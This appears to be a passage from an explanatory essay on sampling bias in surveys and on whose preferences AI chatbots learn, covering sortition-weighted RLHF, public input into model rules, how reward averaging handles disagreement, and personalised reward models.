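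The Census survey is the clearer warning because it did weight by education and race and still missed by 14 points. Its respondents must have differed from other people of the same age, sex, education, race and state in some way related to vaccination. Bradley and colleagues suggest one possibility is political allegiance, which neither of the large surveys weighted by. Axios–Ipsos weighted by it in six of the 11 waves they studied, but its sample already resembled the country on education before weighting, and the panel's operator had lent tablets to members without internet access. Bradley and colleagues attribute the poll's accuracy more to recruitment than to later adjustment.

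In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) argue that the Delphi–Facebook survey, which their research group at Carnegie Mellon University runs, performs well for its intended goals. They also argue that the data defect correlation measures performance on only one task, estimating a single figure for a whole population. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that the survey was meant for comparisons between places, times and groups. A constant error would cancel out of such comparisons, but the error grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 17 in May, so the survey also greatly overstated how fast vaccination was rising. Its ranking of the states did improve, with its correlation with the official ranking rising from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May.

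Surveys outside the United States also had large errors of this kind. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with a vaccination benchmark and finds significant errors in 29. The median error across all 34 was 9.8 points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, the weighted estimates from a Facebook survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a survey about a tenth of the size.

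The Xbox poll probably succeeded mainly because Wang and colleagues knew how each respondent had voted in 2008 and which party they favoured. People who voted for Obama that year, call themselves Democrats and describe their views as liberal disagree little about whom to vote for, so self-selection within that group can't distort the result much. The 2008 exit polls also showed how common each such combination of traits was. Someone who wants to correct a survey about broken promises has no comparable record of how the nation judged them in the past, and age and education may predict the answers only weakly.

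### Choosing a representative panel from AI raters

Weighting can also change whose preferences a chatbot learns. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, using the PRISM dataset, whose raters come from many countries. *Sortition* is the selection of decision-makers by lottery, as in a citizens' assembly.

They set quotas for seven traits, among them religion, education and marital status, to match the adult population of the United States. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 members. Many different panels would do, so an algorithm assigned a probability to each of them. It made the smallest chance of selection for any rater as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. From this lottery Sana and colleagues derived two training schemes:

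- For the *hard panel*, they drew one panel of 145 and trained only on its 5,737 comparisons.
- For the *soft panel*, they kept all 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters, but weighted each rater by their chance of selection.

They trained versions of Meta's Llama models on each set of data, on all the comparisons without weights, and on the 230 raters in PRISM's own census-matched American sample. They then tested the models using 75 principles that a representative group of Americans had helped to write. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle and ranked the models' answers.

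In the largest models, with 8 billion parameters, the hard panel's answer beat the unweighted model's in 61.8% of comparisons. The soft panel's answer did so in only 52.0% (confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The model trained on the American sample came second overall. The ranking was the same at two smaller model sizes.

Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters produce models that better reflect the values of a representative public. However, they also prove that the soft panel's training objective equals the average of the hard panel's objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. The two schemes are therefore equally representative on average, so something other than representativeness must explain why the hard panel did so much better. The hard panel may have been a lucky draw, since they trained on only one, and their confidence intervals cover variation in the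 rankings but not in who sat on the panel.

Dataset size may also explain the differences between the models. Each model received the same number of training updates, so the hard panel's model was trained on each comparison about 20 times and the unweighted model on each one twice. To check whether the hard panel had just changed its model more, Sana and colleagues retrained that model with fewer updates. The models' order stayed the same and the gaps between them shrank slightly, but the retrained model was still trained on each comparison about a dozen times. A better control would use several panels of 145 raters drawn without quotas.

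Even the soft panel's small advantage could have come either from adjusting for demographic traits or from correcting for how many comparisons each rater supplied, since its weights did both. The unweighted scheme counts every comparison equally, which gives more influence to raters who supplied more of them.

The hard panel was also meant to represent Americans, but only 56 of its 145 members took part in PRISM's United States study. Another 27 were in the British study, and most of the others were elsewhere. A Briton may not answer like an American of the same age and religion, so quotas for those traits did not guarantee that the panel met the second condition for post-stratification. Because an AI model judged the answers, the experiment also does not show whether Americans would prefer them.

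### Asking the public for rules

The 75 principles came from an earlier experiment with Anthropic. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) let members of the public propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals through Polis, an online deliberation website. According to Sana and colleagues, the participants were about 1,000 American adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and region. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so few of them can have considered the whole list. The researchers then had to turn the results into principles that a model could follow.

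They then trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with one trained on the developer's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, it tended to recast the question in positive terms where the other model refused to answer. The models did behave differently, but comparing only two can't separate the effect of asking the public from that of using a different list of rules.

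OpenAI, whose Model Spec sets out how its chatbots should behave, asked people about particular answers instead. In its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Three of the four answers represented different opinions about how best to reply, which partly avoids the problem of near-identical options that Zhang and colleagues identified.

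A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The model's rankings were not fully independent of human preferences, because it had been trained on data about them. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec.

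Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, deferred others, and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The exercise produced a revised document but did not measure how much any chatbot's behaviour changed.

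In Coyne's terms, these participants supplied evidence and OpenAI kept the authority. The company had practical reasons for this, since people who judged single answers had not been asked to consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would help someone run mass political manipulation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in this kind of public feedback to help keep humanity in control of AI behaviour. But the public has limited control if the company can overrule its vote, however representative the voters are.

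### Averaging a representative pool

Suppose that a developer solves the sampling problem completely, and a perfect random sample of the public compares two answers to the user whose grieving friend does not know about her father's debts. Answer A advises telling her today, and answer B advises waiting. If 60% prefer A, the reward model fits the gap between the two scores that reproduces this share:

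r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

A chatbot trained only to maximise reward will then give answer A every time, and would do so even if the split were 51 to 49, because any lead makes A the best choice. Its answers therefore give no sign that a minority exists, although the reward model has recorded the minority's size.

In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If that model gives A and B equally often, the best policy under the common form of the penalty has

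odds of giving A = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time, exactly the public's share. With β = 0.1, the value that Sana and colleagues used, the odds are about 58 to 1, and it gives A 98% of the time. How much of the disagreement survives therefore depends partly on a technical setting that nobody chose for the purpose.

Reproducing the public's split satisfies fewer people than always giving the majority's answer, though. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, and the chatbot gives A to a random 60% and B to the rest, the share who get the answer they prefer is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Always giving A would satisfy 60%. To satisfy more than 60%, the chatbot would have to match its answers to individual users' preferences or find an answer that both groups can accept.

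Pairwise labels can hide such an answer. Suppose answer C asks when the first payment is due before giving any advice. The table shows how much each group likes each answer on a 0-to-10 scale that means the same for everyone.

| | A: tell her today | B: wait | C: ask about the payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of the public | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 40% of the public | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 7 |

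C has the highest average and nobody dislikes it. But 60% prefer A to C, so a reward model fitted to their choices ranks A first. Each label records which answer someone preferred, but not how strongly. Asking for scores would help only if people used the scale in the same way, and Sana and colleagues did not assume that scores were comparable between conversations even for the same PRISM participant.

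### Learning what individuals prefer

The most direct way to preserve disagreement is to learn a separate reward function for each user, but few users supply enough labels for this. LoRe, a method Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses users' pooled labels to learn a few basic reward functions, then gives each user their own mixture of them. One basic function might favour directness and another caution. Five or ten choices may be enough to estimate a new user's mixture.

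Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's mixture into two parts:

user's weights = weights shared by everyone + that user's own deviation.

To measure how much the personal part improves predictions, they set all the deviations to zero. They tested this on 200 English-speaking raters from Community Alignment, the dataset Zhang and colleagues built. Half of these raters had each supplied more than about 225 comparisons. An off-the-shelf reward model correctly predicted 64% of choices it had not seen. Their own method predicted about 67%, but removing every personal deviation changed that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, adjusting the model to five of their choices made predictions about one percentage point less accurate than treating them like everyone else. Personal deviations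 did not improve predictions on PRISM either.

LoRe predicted about 61% of new choices in Community Alignment, fewer than the off-the-shelf model. It had mostly memorised the choices it was trained on, reproducing 99.5% of them. Bose and colleagues had published higher figures, but Eldagla and colleagues report, based on correspondence with them, that a bug in the data preparation affected those figures.

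A method may find no individual preferences because it is bad at detecting them. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users with known and often opposite preferences. A single shared reward function predicted 52% of these users' choices, while personal reward functions predicted 91%. They also planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, and accuracy on that data rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong and consistent differences from the amount of data available. They caution that the method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the model represents differently.

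The shared function still fails to predict a third of the choices in Community Alignment, so this result doesn't mean that people agree. Some of those choices may be guesses or slips, and others may reflect preferences that apply only to some subjects. A rater who wants bluntness about money and gentleness about death has no general preference for either, so a reward function trained on her answers about money would make a chatbot too blunt about death. Unless developers can tell these possibilities apart, perhaps by repeating some questions, a personalised model may learn mostly noise.

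A cruder alternative is to let users choose among several default behaviours that reflect different values, which OpenAI suggests future work could define. This needs no prediction, but it suits matters of taste better than matters of fact, and someone still has to decide which defaults to offer.

### Stating the limits instead

When weighting cannot make up for people missing from a sample, researchers can still say how far a finding should extend. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (2017), the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical article include a short statement naming the population to which the researchers expect their result to apply and explaining why. The statement would also cover the materials, procedure and historical setting.

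The lecturer might write that she expects undergraduates at similar universities who think of an offer to help as a promise to judge Dana less harshly when there are spare helpers. She would add that she has tested only one story and has no evidence about older adults or more serious promises. She would also say that 70% of her class condemned Dana, but that this is not an estimate for the country.

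A researcher makes her claim easier to test if she states in advance which people she expects it to cover. Suppose she studies undergraduates and claims the effect only for similar students. If another researcher repeats the experiment with pensioners and finds no effect, the result shows a limit that she had allowed for. A well-run failure among similar undergraduates would count directly against her claim, and she could not explain it away by saying that her original students were special. Without the statement, the two researchers could argue for years over whether the result with pensioners meant that the original finding had failed.

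The statement is still only her judgement, and she may be wrong about which traits matter. It can also become boilerplate that authors paste into papers whose titles refer to "people". Its value depends on whether the title and abstract keep to the same limits.

AI developers could write a similar statement for a rater pool, giving the number of effective raters, how the company selected them, their languages and the instructions they followed. The "Who are we aligning to?" section of OpenAI's 2022 paper came close to this. Readers can discount a study's conclusion when they learn that it used only students, but disclosing who the raters were doesn't change a chatbot's answers. Someone who asks it about a friend's grief still gets the answer that its raters preferred.
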